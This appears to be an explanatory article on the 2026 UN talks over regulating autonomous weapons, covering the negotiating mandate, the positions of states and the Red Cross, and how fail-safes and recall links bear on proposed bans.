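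The meeting ran into the early hours of 21 November and gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument", a deliberately neutral word. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

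Most governments wanted a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the conference. The Red Cross cited the 163 states that had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. Because the conference decides by consensus, these states could not overcome opposition from the United States and Russia, which argue that existing law is enough.

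Existing law requires armed forces using these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Arguably, a means of recalling a drone is a feasible precaution whenever a working link is available. But governments could disagree about what is feasible, especially when an enemy is jamming the link, and a specific rule would leave less room for disagreement.

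The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports the Red Cross's concern that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit. A fail-safe limits a weapon's effects, so the Red Cross has a safety reason for its position as well as a legal one.

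The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would need a threshold. If normal accident theory is right, every complex weapon will behave unpredictably in some conditions, so a ban without a threshold would cover Aegis and Patriot too. Negotiators could base the threshold on how much damage a weapon might do before someone or something stopped it. This would allow a weapon that occasionally behaved unpredictably but could do little damage, and forbid one that could fire its whole magazine at the wrong targets.

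A ban on weapons that target people would slow defenders only a little, but armies would find it harder to accept where jamming cuts the link between weapon and operator, as in Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. If control includes the ability to call off an attack, the second ban would cover drones that pick their own targets after losing contact, like those reportedly used near Bakhmut.

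The experts' two years end in late 2028, more than a year after the American command for autonomous warfare is due to begin operating. Their proposals will therefore have to deal with weapons that armed forces have already bought, and adding a way to stop a weapon is usually harder once it is in service than during its design.
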